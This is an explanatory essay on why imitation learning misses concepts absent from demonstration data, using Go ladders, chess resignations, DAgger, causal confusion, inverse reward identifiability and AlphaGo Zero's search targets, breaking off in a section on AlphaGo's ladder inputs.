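# Teaching concepts that never show up in behavioral demonstration data

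## What demonstrations show and what they leave out

In learning from demonstration, an expert performs a task, and a learner studies the record and tries to act the same way. People learn crafts like this, and engineers use the method to train programs that drive cars, control robots and play board games. A *demonstration*, or trajectory, is a record of the situations an expert met and the actions the expert took in them. The simplest way to train a program on demonstrations is *behavioral cloning*, in which the program learns to predict the expert's action from the situation. *Chessformer* (2026) introduces a current example, the chess model Maia-3. Its developers trained it on fast games from the website Lichess. Given a position and both players' ratings, it predicts the move made by the player whose turn it is, including mistakes.

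Demonstrations don't show the disasters an expert avoids or how to handle situations the expert never meets. Yet understanding these may be a large part of the expertise. An unusually clear example is the ladder in the board game Go, which every beginner learns but strong players almost never play out.

### How a ladder works

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Each player tries to surround more empty territory than the other, and can also capture stones. The empty points next to a stone along the lines, not diagonally, are its *liberties*. Stones of one color on adjacent points form a *group* and share their liberties. (The British Go Association's *How to Play* calls this a "string" and uses "group" for several strings close together.) A player captures an opponent's group by filling its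 last liberty, and the whole group comes off the board. A group with one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent threatens to capture it on the next move.

Suppose a white stone is at D4, with black stones at C4, D3, E3 and D5. (Letters give the column from the left, skipping I, and numbers give the row from the bottom.) The white stone has one liberty, E4, and it is White's turn.

White can try to run by extending to E4, which gives the two white stones two liberties, F4 and E5. If Black filled E5, White could extend to F4, gain three liberties and escape. So Black plays F4, which is atari. White extends to E5, which has open points at E6 and F5, and Black blocks at E6, which is atari again. The next moves are White F5, Black G5, White F6, Black F7, White G6, Black H6. Each white move raises the group from one liberty to two, and each black move cuts it back to one, as the group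 climbs like a staircase toward the upper right corner. On an otherwise empty board it dies there. White's twenty-ninth move, at T18 on the right edge, leaves a single liberty in the corner, and Black fills it and captures thirty white stones.

If a white stone is already at K10, the center of the board, when the chase starts, it acts as a *ladder breaker*. The first ten exchanges go exactly as before, but White's eleventh move, at K9, connects the running group to that stone, which gives the group three liberties. Black can fill only one of them, so there is no atari and the chase is over.

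The failed capture also leaves Black's own stones weak. The chasing stones stand diagonally from one another and share liberties, so a white stone at G4, for instance, puts the black stones at F4 and G5 in atari together, and Black can save only one. Pandanet's *Day Eight*, a lesson from an online Go server's beginners' course, warns that the chasing side ends up with many such defects. The lesson also has a pair of exercises that differ only in the position of one white stone. The ladder works in the first exercise but fails in the second, where that stone is one line further over.

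Go players call this kind of looking ahead "reading". A ladder across the whole board can take more than fifty moves, but nearly all of them are forced, so even amateurs can read one. A player who has read the ladder has little reason to play it. If it works, White does not try to escape, because doing so would lose thirty stones instead of one. Black often doesn't need to finish the capture either, since the rules let the players leave a doomed stone on the board and remove it at the end. If the ladder fails, Black does not start it. Either way, the players do not play out the sequence that explains their choice.

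### Ladders in the game records

A typical example is a game played on 10 June 2000 between two 6-dan professionals, Kono Takashi (White) and Mizokami Tomochika (Black). The Australian Go Association's *Advanced Ladder tactics* (2023) explains that White could have pushed up and cut Black's stones apart. Black would have answered with a ladder. White's cut would have broken that ladder, but Black could then have forced a second one and captured the white stones. White saw the ladder and changed direction, so the game record contains the change of direction but none of these moves.

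According to the encyclopedia of GoGoD, a large database of Go games, there is barely a game without a ladder, but "very, very few are played out". John Fairbairn quoted the article in a forum thread, *Broken ladder games* (2021), which also includes an example of a ladder missing from the game record. In 1952 the professional Yamabe Toshiro resigned a game against Kitani Minoru after misreading a ladder. People know the reason only because a newspaper reporter happened to meet Yamabe on the steps of the Japanese Go association and asked why the game had ended so early.

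In March 2016, days before the program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol, members of the same forum discussed what this means for a machine. AlphaGo had a *policy network*, a neural network that estimates which move to play, and a *value network*, which estimates who will win. It combined them with *search*, which examines possible continuations before choosing a move. According to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, its developers at DeepMind first trained it to imitate human games, then used *self-play*, in which a program trains on games it plays against itself.

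A forum member called Cassandra argued that the human games could not have taught AlphaGo about ladders, because nobody at that level plays out a ladder that fails, or one that works unless it is very short and near the edge. hanspi, who started the thread, had already searched GoGoD's 88,000 games and found only about 50 stretches of ladder (*Ko fight example for non-players*, 2016). A second search, for a ladder pattern of 5 by 5 points, found 44 games, or about one in 2,000, so the claim was "almost, but not quite, true". The ladders hanspi checked ran through the center into positions so tangled that probably neither player could tell who would profit, and hanspi thought a program would learn the wrong thing from them.

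Another member objected that Lee Sedol had played out a long broken ladder in a famous game and won. Go4Go, an archive of professional games, dates the game to 23 April 2003, and Lee's opponent resigned. A later thread, *Best broken ladder* (2018), describes how Lee accepted a losing ladder to get a move on the other side of the board that killed a group there. Cassandra answered that AlphaGo would not learn from incidents that do not recur. That seems right for a learner that only copies. One game won with a broken ladder is little help in working out why broken ladders usually lose, and if anything it suggests that they work.

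These are hobbyists' counts, and a pattern search can miss things, but they agree with what GoGoD's encyclopedia reports. AlphaGo's developers gave the network the computed outcome of ladders as an input. Human students can often find the missing sequences in commentary. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected about 10,000 annotated games, many of which include variations, which are lines of moves that a commentator gives but nobody played.

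### Parried threats and resigned games in chess

Chess has the same gap in two places. A king under attack is in *check*, and the player must deal with the attack at once. If that is impossible, it is *checkmate* and the game is over. One of the first traps that children learn aims White's queen and bishop at the pawn on f7, which only Black's king protects. If Black overlooks the threat, the queen takes the pawn on the fourth move and it is checkmate. Competent players see the threat and stop it, for example by pushing a pawn into the queen's path, and the game goes on. A collection of their games therefore contains the pawn move but not the checkmate it is meant to prevent.

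The other gap comes at the end of the game, when a player who sees that the position is lost resigns. Olson (2014) analyzed more than 650,000 tournament games in *A data-driven exploration of the evolution of chess* and found that fewer than 2 percent of expert games ended in checkmate in 2014, down from 8 percent in 1850. Olson's explanation is that experts foresee the mate and resign or agree to a draw well before it, though the growing share of draws may also account for some of the decline. Among 271 million online games by players of all levels in the FICS Games Database, about 22 percent ended in checkmate and 44 percent in resignation. The comparison is imperfect because over a quarter of the online games ended when a player ran out of time, but it suggests that demonstrations from stronger players contain checkmate less often.

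Go players also resign lost games, and how often they do so can indicate their strength. *Evaluating Go Game Records for Prediction of Player Attributes* (2015) proposes counting how often a player loses by resignation and how often by a final count of points, because many weak players play lost games to the end while professionals resign without hesitation.

A resignation is also hard to interpret. At the highest level, the reasons can be so subtle that it takes work to see why a player gave up, as a chess column in The Washington Times (2025) remarked. Sometimes the player is wrong to resign. According to Chess History's *Resignation in Chess*, a newspaper that printed Josef Cukierman's 1929 Paris game against Frédéric Lazard pointed out that Cukierman had resigned by mistake. The record contains the player's judgment about the rest of the game but not the moves that would have tested it.

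### Three kinds of absence

Here, a *concept* is a property of a situation that a learner can represent and use, such as "this group can be captured in a ladder" or "this king is one move from mate". A concept has *counterfactual relevance* when it matters because of what would happen after an action that wasn't taken or in a situation that didn't arise. The ladder matters in this way whenever White decides not to run. Such concepts can be missing from demonstrations in three ways.

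The ladder and the parried mate are cases of an *avoided outcome*. The concept affects what the expert does, but the outcome the expert is avoiding never appears in the record. Such cases are common in everyday life. A careful cook, for example, turns pan handles toward the wall so that children can't reach them, and a film of the kitchen would show the turned handles but never a child being scalded.

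With an *unmet condition*, the situation in which the concept would matter never arises. A driver may know how to steer out of a skid and go years without skidding. Footage of that driver in a dry summer would look the same if the driver lacked this skill.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, deliberately left a condition out of the training data. They trained chess models only on games without a check, then tested them at the first check of a new game. A check makes most of the usual moves illegal, which had never happened in the training games. The legal reply the models ranked highest still matched the player's choice in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models with ordinary training.

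They were worse at telling which replies were legal. Marosi and Antal tested this with pairs of positions in which the same two moves swap legality, so a model has to prefer one move on the first board and the other on the second. A ranking that ignored the board would score zero. The smallest model got both boards right in 65 percent of pairs and the largest in 78 percent, compared with 93 to 97 percent for models with ordinary training.

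So a learner can acquire part of a skill even if the condition that calls for it never occurs in the data. Some of the help probably came from related rules, such as the ban on moves that expose the king, which applies even when a player is not in check. In a related experiment, the models could still read the replies to check but received no training signal from them. When Marosi and Antal also removed the signal from positions where a move would expose the king, their estimate of how much the rest of the data contributed to the skill fell by 63 percent. Removing other positions at random lowered it by 19 or 33 percent. How much a learner can make up in this way presumably depends on how many concepts closely related to the missing one appear in the data.

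A *confounded concept* always appears together with another feature that predicts the same actions. The breaker at K10 happens to stand on a star point, one of the nine marked points on a Go board where players put handicap stones. Star points are good places for breakers because they are spaced just closely enough that a ladder cannot slip between stones on them, as a member of the forum thread *Fewest stones needed to break all ladders* (2013) pointed out. If every stone that broke a ladder in a set of games stood on a star point, and every ladder that worked had no enemy star-point stone anywhere on the board, a learner could conclude that stones on star points stop ladders. It would then misjudge a white stone at M12, which breaks the ladder from D4 but is not on a star point, and one at D16, which is on a star point but does not affect that ladder.

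For example, a gardener waters the beds when the soil is dry, and one summer it is dry every morning. An apprentice who watches that summer could learn "water when the soil is dry" or "water in the morning", because both rules fit every day.

Of these examples, only the ladder, the outcome experts avoid, affects their choices in a way that a learner could distinguish from other explanations. In two positions that are identical except for the stone at K10, a strong player with White abandons the stone at D4 in one and runs with it in the other. Given enough pairs like that, a learner could notice that a distant stone changes the decision, even if nobody ever plays the ladder out. There is no such pair for the skid, because drivers who understand ice make the same choices all summer as drivers who don't. The gardener's choices do depend on the soil, but the time of day explains all of them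 equally well.

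## Why copying behavior leaves some concepts undetermined

Suppose an expert met the situations $s_1, \dots, s_N$ and took the actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, written $\pi(a \mid s)$. Behavioral cloning looks for the policy with the smallest loss

$$L(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}.$$

If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 1, that term is zero. The lower the probability, the larger the term. The same loss is the basis for training language models, which predict each piece of a text from what comes before it, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

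The sum runs only over situations in the record, so two policies that give the same probabilities in all of those situations have the same loss, even if they differ elsewhere. The demonstrations therefore provide no reason to choose one over the other. In the case of the driver who goes all summer without a skid, one policy might steer out of a skid and the other might brake hard. More footage of dry roads would not distinguish them, and neither would a test on held-out footage that was also filmed on dry roads.

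Where the demonstrations don't determine the policy, the learner's built-in preferences, or *inductive bias*, do. These preferences come from the network's design, its starting weights and the training procedure. Neural networks tend to treat similar-looking situations alike, so a network that has never encountered ice will probably drive on it as it does on similar-looking roads, which may or may not be the right thing to do.

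*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves a precise version of this argument for a worst case, in which the expert's action in each situation was picked at random in advance. The data show the expert's action in every situation they contain but leave all actions equally likely in the others. With ten possible actions, any learner would be right in those other situations one time in ten. Real expertise has more structure, and a learner can draw on related rules, as the chess models trained without checks did.

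### Rare concepts and absent ones

Many concepts matter only occasionally. A simple calculation with made-up numbers illustrates how strongly the data favor learning one of these.

A position is *decisive* for a concept if having or lacking the concept changes the right action. If a fraction $r$ of positions are decisive, and a model without the concept has $D$ nats of extra loss on each of them, then learning the concept lowers the average loss per position by $r \times D$ nats. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

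Let $r = 0.0001$ and $D = 2$. With an extra loss of 2 nats, a model without the concept gives the expert's move about a seventh of the probability it would give with the concept, for instance 10 percent instead of 74. A million positions contain 100 informative ones, so learning the concept saves 200 nats in total. If the model loses 1.5 nats on an average position, its total loss is 1.5 million nats, and the saving is one part in 7,500 of that. An engineer who watched only the average loss would hardly notice whether the model had learned the concept.

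Whether 200 nats is enough depends on how hard the concept is for the learner to represent. If we score a model by adding the length of its description to its loss, including the concept improves the score when describing it takes less than 200 nats, which is about 289 bits or 36 characters of plain text. With ten million positions the gain would be 2,000 nats, so a rare concept becomes easier to learn as the dataset grows. But if $r = 0$, the gain is zero no matter how many positions the dataset contains.

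For an avoided outcome, $r$ can be quite large. Nearly every game of Go involves a ladder, so ladders should change the move in many positions. Working out why is difficult, because the learner sees White abandon a stone and has to find, from many such choices, a rule about a diagonal path across the board. A cruder rule, such as "don't run with a stone in atari", may predict most of the same moves. The ladder concept then improves the loss only where the cruder rule fails, such as when a distant stone makes it safe to run.

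With an unmet condition, $r$ is zero. With a confounded concept, decisive positions may be common, but $D$ is zero because a model that uses the other feature predicts just as well. For the gardener's apprentice, $D$ would be positive if the watering can stayed in the shed on a single wet morning. In practice, two features seldom coincide perfectly, but the learner can tell them apart only from the exceptions. If the wrong feature predicts the same action as the right one in 99.9 percent of decisive positions, only one in a thousand is informative.

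The product $r \times D$ measures only the direct gain. A learner can also pick up a concept because it helps with something else.

### Errors that compound

When a program only predicts an expert's actions, a mistake doesn't affect the next example, but when the program acts, a mistake changes what it meets next. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's situations, and the task takes $T$ steps, its extra loss relative to the expert can grow as $T^2\epsilon$ rather than $T\epsilon$.

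Suppose a task has 100 steps, and a learner makes a mistake on one step in a thousand while it stays on the expert's path. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the learner would average 0.1 mistakes per run. If it instead gets every step wrong after its first mistake, because it has never seen an expert in that situation, it averages about five.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner first trains by ordinary cloning, then performs the task itself. For each situation the learner reached, the expert gives the action it should have taken. The learner trains again on these answers and the original demonstrations together, and the cycle repeats.

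One experiment compared behavioral cloning with DAgger in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track floating in space that a badly steered kart falls off. A human demonstrated the steering. More demonstration laps did not improve cloning, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of about a thousand data points each.

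In a second test, on a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert was too skilled to end up there and so no demonstration began from that position. DAgger added those positions to the training data, and Mario learned to get unstuck. With the best version of DAgger, he covered an average distance of about 3,030 per stage, out of a full length of 4,200 to 4,300.

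DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most roughly $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the learner itself reaches and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When an expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. But $u$ can be as large as $T$ if a wrong action ruins everything that follows, and the guarantee is then no better than the one for cloning.

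So DAgger can add data on conditions that the learner's own mistakes bring about, including outcomes the expert avoids. For example, a cloned Go player that wrongly ran with the white stone at D4 would end up in a ladder, where the expert could show the right response move by move. But a player that had already copied the habit of abandoning such stones would never reach the ladder, so the expert would have nothing new to answer. DAgger also can't add data on conditions that neither the expert nor the learner meets, such as icy roads when all the driving is done in July.

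Interactive imitation learning also needs a willing expert. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls this impractical in many settings, because a person must give quick, mentally demanding commands without seeing them take effect. It argues that the expert is often unnecessary. If the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, plain cloning works with enough data. If it can't, but the expert visits every situation at least occasionally, recorded demonstrations and a simulator can correct the problem. The paper considers an interactive expert unavoidable when the learner can't represent the policy and the expert never visits some situations.

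Foster and colleagues later showed that the quadratic penalty is less general than many researchers had thought. Suppose the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and the expert's policy is one of the finite set $\Pi$ that the learner can represent. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, a learner that minimizes the loss $L$ then falls short of the expert's average total reward by at most

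$$\frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $R$ is the largest total reward a run can bring and $n$ is the number of demonstrations. If reward comes at every step, $R$ grows in proportion to $T$, and so does the bound, as long as the learner uses the same parameters at every step. Nearly all practical systems do. Under these conditions, asking the expert during training brings no general improvement. Foster and colleagues note that their result may not account for learners unable to represent the expert. The kart's controller, a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, was probably one of those.

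This bound concerns average reward in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. Lacking a concept that matters in one run out of 10,000 lowers that average by at most $R/10{,}000$, so a learner without the concept can still earn nearly as much reward as the expert. If a concept never matters in that environment, lacking it doesn't lower the average at all.

### Causal confusion

A learner can also fail because it has too much information. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe two programs that learn to drive from the same footage, except that the dashboard is covered for the second. The first program sees a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, so it can learn to brake when the light is on. That rule fits the footage very well but is useless on the road, because the light only comes on once the car is braking.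 The second program can't see the light, so it has to learn to brake from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian.

They tested this on five standard control tasks, including the video game Pong. They trained learners with and without access to the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen, and kept the networks and demonstrations otherwise the same. All the learners predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations, but those given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, they had lower prediction loss than the others but scored worse when they played.

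De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving programs in the game Grand Theft Auto V. The program that knew the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered only a little over half the distance the other program did and had nearly twice as many collisions, 6.5 against 3.4.

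The calculation with $r$ and $D$ helps explain this. At ten frames per second, a driver who brakes for three seconds is braking in 30 frames of the video. The rule "do what you did in the last frame" predicts 29 of them correctly and fails only in the first, when the driver reacts to the pedestrian. Frames that distinguish the two explanations are rare, but the data contains some.

Spencer and colleagues objected to the causal description on similar grounds. In statistics, a confounder is usually a hidden common cause, but here the learner could observe everything relevant. With unlimited data covering all situations, cloning would find the right rule. They attributed the failure to limited data or a limited model, made worse by feedback. When a program brakes by mistake, the next frame shows the car braking, so the program keeps braking. If they are right, the brake light problem comes mostly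 from rare evidence, and more varied data can solve it. The gardener's summer is different because dry soil and morning always occur together.

De Haan and colleagues proposed training one network that can act on any subset of the input features, then finding out which subset works. They did this either by letting the network perform the task with different subsets and looking at the total score, or by asking the expert about situations in which the subsets led to different actions. In the two simplest tasks, running the network recovered the true causes after tens of runs. Asking the expert also helped there, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds to reach similar scores in one task and tens of thousands in the other. In the video games, only the scores helped. Both methods add evidence that the demonstrations lack, as would a teacher who told the apprentice to check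 the soil.

Later researchers looked for evidence that was easier to collect. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) concentrates on the most common case, in which a learner repeats its previous action. Because the misleading feature is known in advance, the learner never has to act in the environment during training. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the starting state of a task, which an engineer can often choose. This helps to identify features that do not influence the expert, so that the learner can ignore them. They tested the method on two simple control systems and needed neither a score nor further answers from the expert.

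Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem with robots. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, they call it a standing hazard of imitation learning, for which each instance has so far needed its own fix. They wanted to leave a large robot model unchanged and add a small module that learns corrections whenever a human operator takes over. The module's target is the operator's action minus the large model's planned action. They proved that giving the module the planned action as an input, though a natural choice, turns the task into ordinary cloning, because the module can cancel the planned action exactly and must then learn the operator's whole action from scratch. More data does not help, because the cancellation is part of the exact solution. Once they removed that input, two hours of human data raised a robot's success at inserting a plug into a socket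 from 10 to 53 percent.

### Inferring what the expert wants

Instead of copying an expert's actions, a learner might try to work out what the actions are for. *Inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the expert is trying to collect as much reward as possible, and infers from the expert's behavior a *reward function*, which assigns a number to what happens at each step. A learner that knew the reward function could plan for situations the expert never met, which would be an advantage over cloning. But the same behavior usually fits many reward functions.

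In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterized the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero everywhere, which is useless because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, it makes every policy optimal and so explains any behavior. Ng and Russell therefore had to add a criterion of their own that did not come from the expert. One criterion they used, a reasonable one, was to prefer rewards under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

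Even among sensible rewards, some differences never affect behavior. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell described a way of changing a reward, called *potential shaping*, that leaves the best policies the same in every environment. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each situation $s$, and replace the reward $R$ for going from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

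The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In effect, the agent receives a bonus for entering a situation and loses it on leaving. Over a whole course of action, the bonuses cancel except the one for the starting situation, which is the same whatever the agent does. An observer therefore can't tell from the agent's choices whether the bonuses exist.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains open for an expert who chooses better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Such an expert reveals more than a perfect one, because the frequencies show how much better one action is than another. They still do not show how good the situation itself is. For any values $v(s)$ that an observer cares to assign to the situations, there is a reward that fits the behavior:

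$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') + v(s).$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how random the expert's choices are, and $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With ten situations and four actions in each, the reward consists of 40 numbers. The action probabilities in each situation add up to one, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, which leaves ten degrees of freedom in the reward.

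More observations of the same expert in the same environment would not reduce the ten. Cao and colleagues showed that if two experts have the same reward but live in sufficiently different environments, or care about the future to different degrees, their combined behavior determines the reward up to a constant. This works because an action can be attractive for what it brings now or for where it leads, and a patient person weighs these differently from an impatient one. Even so, an observer learns nothing about the reward in situations that nobody can reach.

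Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extended the analysis to other kinds of data and asked when the ambiguity matters. It usually doesn't if the learner only has to act well in the expert's environment, since the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behavior there. It matters more if the learner has to act in a different environment. When the reward depends on where an action leads, an observer can infer only the average reward over the possible results. The observer could raise the reward for one result and lower it for another without changing that average or contradicting the data. But the average would change in an environment where the action leads to those results with different probabilities. Skalse and colleagues proved that wherever the probabilities differ, the average reward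 in the new environment could take any value, even if the averages in the first are known.

An expert who never makes mistakes visits only some of the reachable situations. The reward in the others could be almost anything, as long as it isn't high enough to make the expert want to go there.

Suppose an expert repeatedly chooses between a safe option worth 10 and one that causes a spill, and always takes the safe one. The record contains no spills. A learner can infer from it that a spill is worth less than 10, but values of 9, 0 and −100 all fit equally well. As long as the learner faces only these two options, it will choose correctly with any of those values.

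Now suppose the learner has a third option, which is worth 12 with a probability of 95 percent and causes a spill with a probability of 5 percent. If a spill is worth 0, the new option is worth $0.95 \times 12 + 0.05 \times 0 = 11.4$, and the learner should take it. If a spill is worth −100, the option is worth $11.4 - 5 = 6.4$, and the learner should stay with the safe one. The two are equally good when a spill is worth −28. The right choice therefore depends on whether a spill is worth more or less than −28, but the expert's choices showed only that it is worth less than 10.

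An expert who sometimes makes mistakes would help in principle, but perhaps not in practice. Suppose each point of difference in value multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by $e$, about 2.7. If a spill is worth 0, the expert causes one about once in 22,000 choices, which a large dataset could reveal. If it is worth −28, the rate falls to about once in 32 quadrillion choices. A record without spills could show that they are worse than 0, but no realistic record would show whether they are worse than −28. The worse an outcome is, the less often a competent expert lets it happen, and the harder it is to learn how bad it is from the expert's behavior. The same is true of values that people hold firmly but seldom have to act on.

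A Go program that has the rules can learn about ladders by playing out the chase itself, even if no expert ever has. The rules determine how losing thirty stones affects the score.

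## Search, self-play and the ladder in Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from the rules alone, without any human games. It started with random moves and trained only on games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. For every move in its self-play games, the training data also included the result of a search through moves the program could have played instead, which records of expert play don't contain.

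### How an unplayed move becomes training data

AlphaGo Zero used one neural network as both its policy network and its value network. The network's input was the stones on the board, their arrangement over the previous seven moves, and the color to play. From these it computed a probability for each move, called the *prior*, and a value between −1 (the player to move is losing) and 1 (winning).

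Before each move, the program ran a *Monte Carlo tree search* of 1,600 simulations, which took about 0.4 seconds. A simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves already in the search tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position once, and the program adds it to the tree. For every move along the path, the program then updates the visit count $N(s,a)$ (the number of simulations that have gone through the move) and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions those simulations reached.

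On its way down the tree, a simulation always takes the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the prior and $c$ is a constant. The first term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The second favors moves with a high prior and few visits. A move with a high prior therefore gets many of the early simulations, but it goes on getting them only if the positions beyond it look good.

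The white stone at D4 is again in atari on a board without a ladder breaker. To use made-up numbers, a partly trained network might give a prior of 0.40 to running at E4 and 0.30 to a good move elsewhere. The early simulations mostly explore the run. As they get further into the chase, they reach positions that the network evaluates as lost for White. The average value of E4 drops, and later simulations go elsewhere. By the end, 80 of the 1,600 simulations have gone through E4. The program divides each move's visit count by the total to get its training target, which for E4 is 80/1,600, or 0.05. White never runs in the game, but training still pushes the network's probability of running from 0.40 toward 0.05.

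This can happen even when E4 looks only somewhat worse than the good move. Silver and colleagues did not publish the constant $c$, but *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) used 1.5 in an open reimplementation of the method. With that constant and about 1,400 visits to the good move, these counts are in balance when E4's average value is roughly 0.28 lower than the good move's, a difference of 14 percentage points in the chance of winning.

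For each position $s$ in a game, the program stores the search target $\pi$ and the final result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term is the squared error of the network's value $v$. The second is large when the network gives a low probability $p_a$ to a move that the search visited often. The third, scaled by a small constant $k$, penalizes large parameters, which makes it harder for the network to memorize its data. If the search had put all its visits on one move, the second term would be the behavioral cloning loss for that position, with the search as the expert. The improved network then guides the next searches, which produce better targets. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games this way over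 the three days.

A human game record of the same position would contain only the move White played. Silver and colleagues trained a comparison network on such records by setting the target to 1 for the human's move and 0 for all others. If White played elsewhere, E4 gets a 0, as does every other move White didn't play, whether second-best or absurd. The search target is graded, and it is available in any position the program reaches, including ones no expert would. It also changes with the ladder breaker. If White had a stone at K10, a search that followed the chase far enough would find that White escapes, and E4 would gain visits.

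Only this summary of the search enters the training data. After each move, AlphaGo Zero kept the part of the tree below the move it had played and discarded the rest, so the network did not train on the positions inside a rejected ladder. It trained on them only if the program actually played into them. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picked moves in proportion to their visits, so it would run at E4 about one time in twenty, and the chase and its result would go into the data. From then on it always played the most visited move, and would run into a working ladder only if the search had misjudged it. (The published description leaves open whether the training targets also changed after move 30, as Tian and colleagues point out. In their program the targets stayed proportional to the visits throughout, as in the example here.)

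Self-play data can also supply the endings missing from human records of resigned games. Like professional players, AlphaGo Zero resigned clearly lost games, in its case to save computation. But its developers disabled resignation in a tenth of its games to check that it was not giving up games it could have won, so it played those games to the end.

### When the search never looks

A search can also miss a good move. Suppose the breaker at K10 makes running correct, but the network gives E4 a prior of only 0.001. In AlphaGo Zero, an unvisited move starts with an average value of 0. With $c$ at 1.5 again, the second term of the selection formula for E4 reaches only 0.06 after 1,600 simulations. If the most-visited move has an average value of 0.3 throughout, no simulation tries E4, and the training target repeats the network's mistake.

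AlphaGo Zero mixed random noise into the priors for the current position so that any move had some chance of a visit. KataGo, the program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020), learns in much the same way. While developing it, Wu found in informal tests that the noise did not always help. Even when the noise led the search to try a good move, the network could at first rate it so low that the search never tried it again.

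Wu addressed this by setting a minimum number of visits for every move that received at least one. The minimum is the square root of $2 \times P \times N$, where $P$ is the move's prior after adding noise and $N$ is the total number of visits so far. A move with a prior of 0.02 is guaranteed about six visits in a search of 1,000. The program then subtracts the forced visits from the training target unless the move turned out to be good, so that the network does not learn to copy the exploration. Without these two steps, KataGo took about 1.25 times as long to reach the same strength.

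Six visits are few for a ladder, because each visit extends a line by at most one move. In the K10 example, White's group gains its third liberty only on the twenty-first move. If the network's evaluations did not improve before then, the search would still reject the run. The ladder is an extreme case because the reason a move is good or bad can lie dozens of moves away, at the end of a single narrow line.

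### Better predictions, weaker play

The network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games correctly predicted the professional's move in 54.3 percent of positions, compared with 49.0 percent for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days of training. But AlphaGo Zero played better, and was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting training. Its network also predicted the winners of the professionals' games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207.

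Tian and colleagues observed something similar in ELF OpenGo. The program's agreement with professional moves leveled off at about 46 percent after 125,000 of 1.5 million training steps, but it kept getting stronger long after that.

These results fit the earlier calculation, in which a rare but decisive concept hardly changes the average prediction loss. They do not show how much of AlphaGo Zero's advantage came from information about unplayed moves, because the human-trained network learned from amateur games while AlphaGo Zero learned from an opponent that kept improving. Silver and colleagues also suggest that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy different from human play, in which case predicting human moves is the wrong measure.

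*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first AlphaGo, in which imitation had an advantage. The developers trained a policy network on human moves, then improved a copy of it through self-play. Without search, the copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. But AlphaGo played better when the original network guided its search. The developers' explanation is that humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while training for wins concentrates on the single best one. If a network puts most of its probability on one move, the search examines fewer alternatives and can miss the best move when the network underestimates it.

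### Ladders from AlphaGo to KataGo

The first AlphaGo didn't have to learn to read ladders. Its policy network received each position as 48 grids of numbers, called *feature planes*. Most held simple facts, such as where the stones were and how many liberties each group had, but two held the results of a separate ladder search. One marked moves that would capture stones in a ladder, and the other marked moves that would escape from one. In the D4 example, the escape plane would contain a 0 at E4 on the open board and a 1 if White had a stone at K10.

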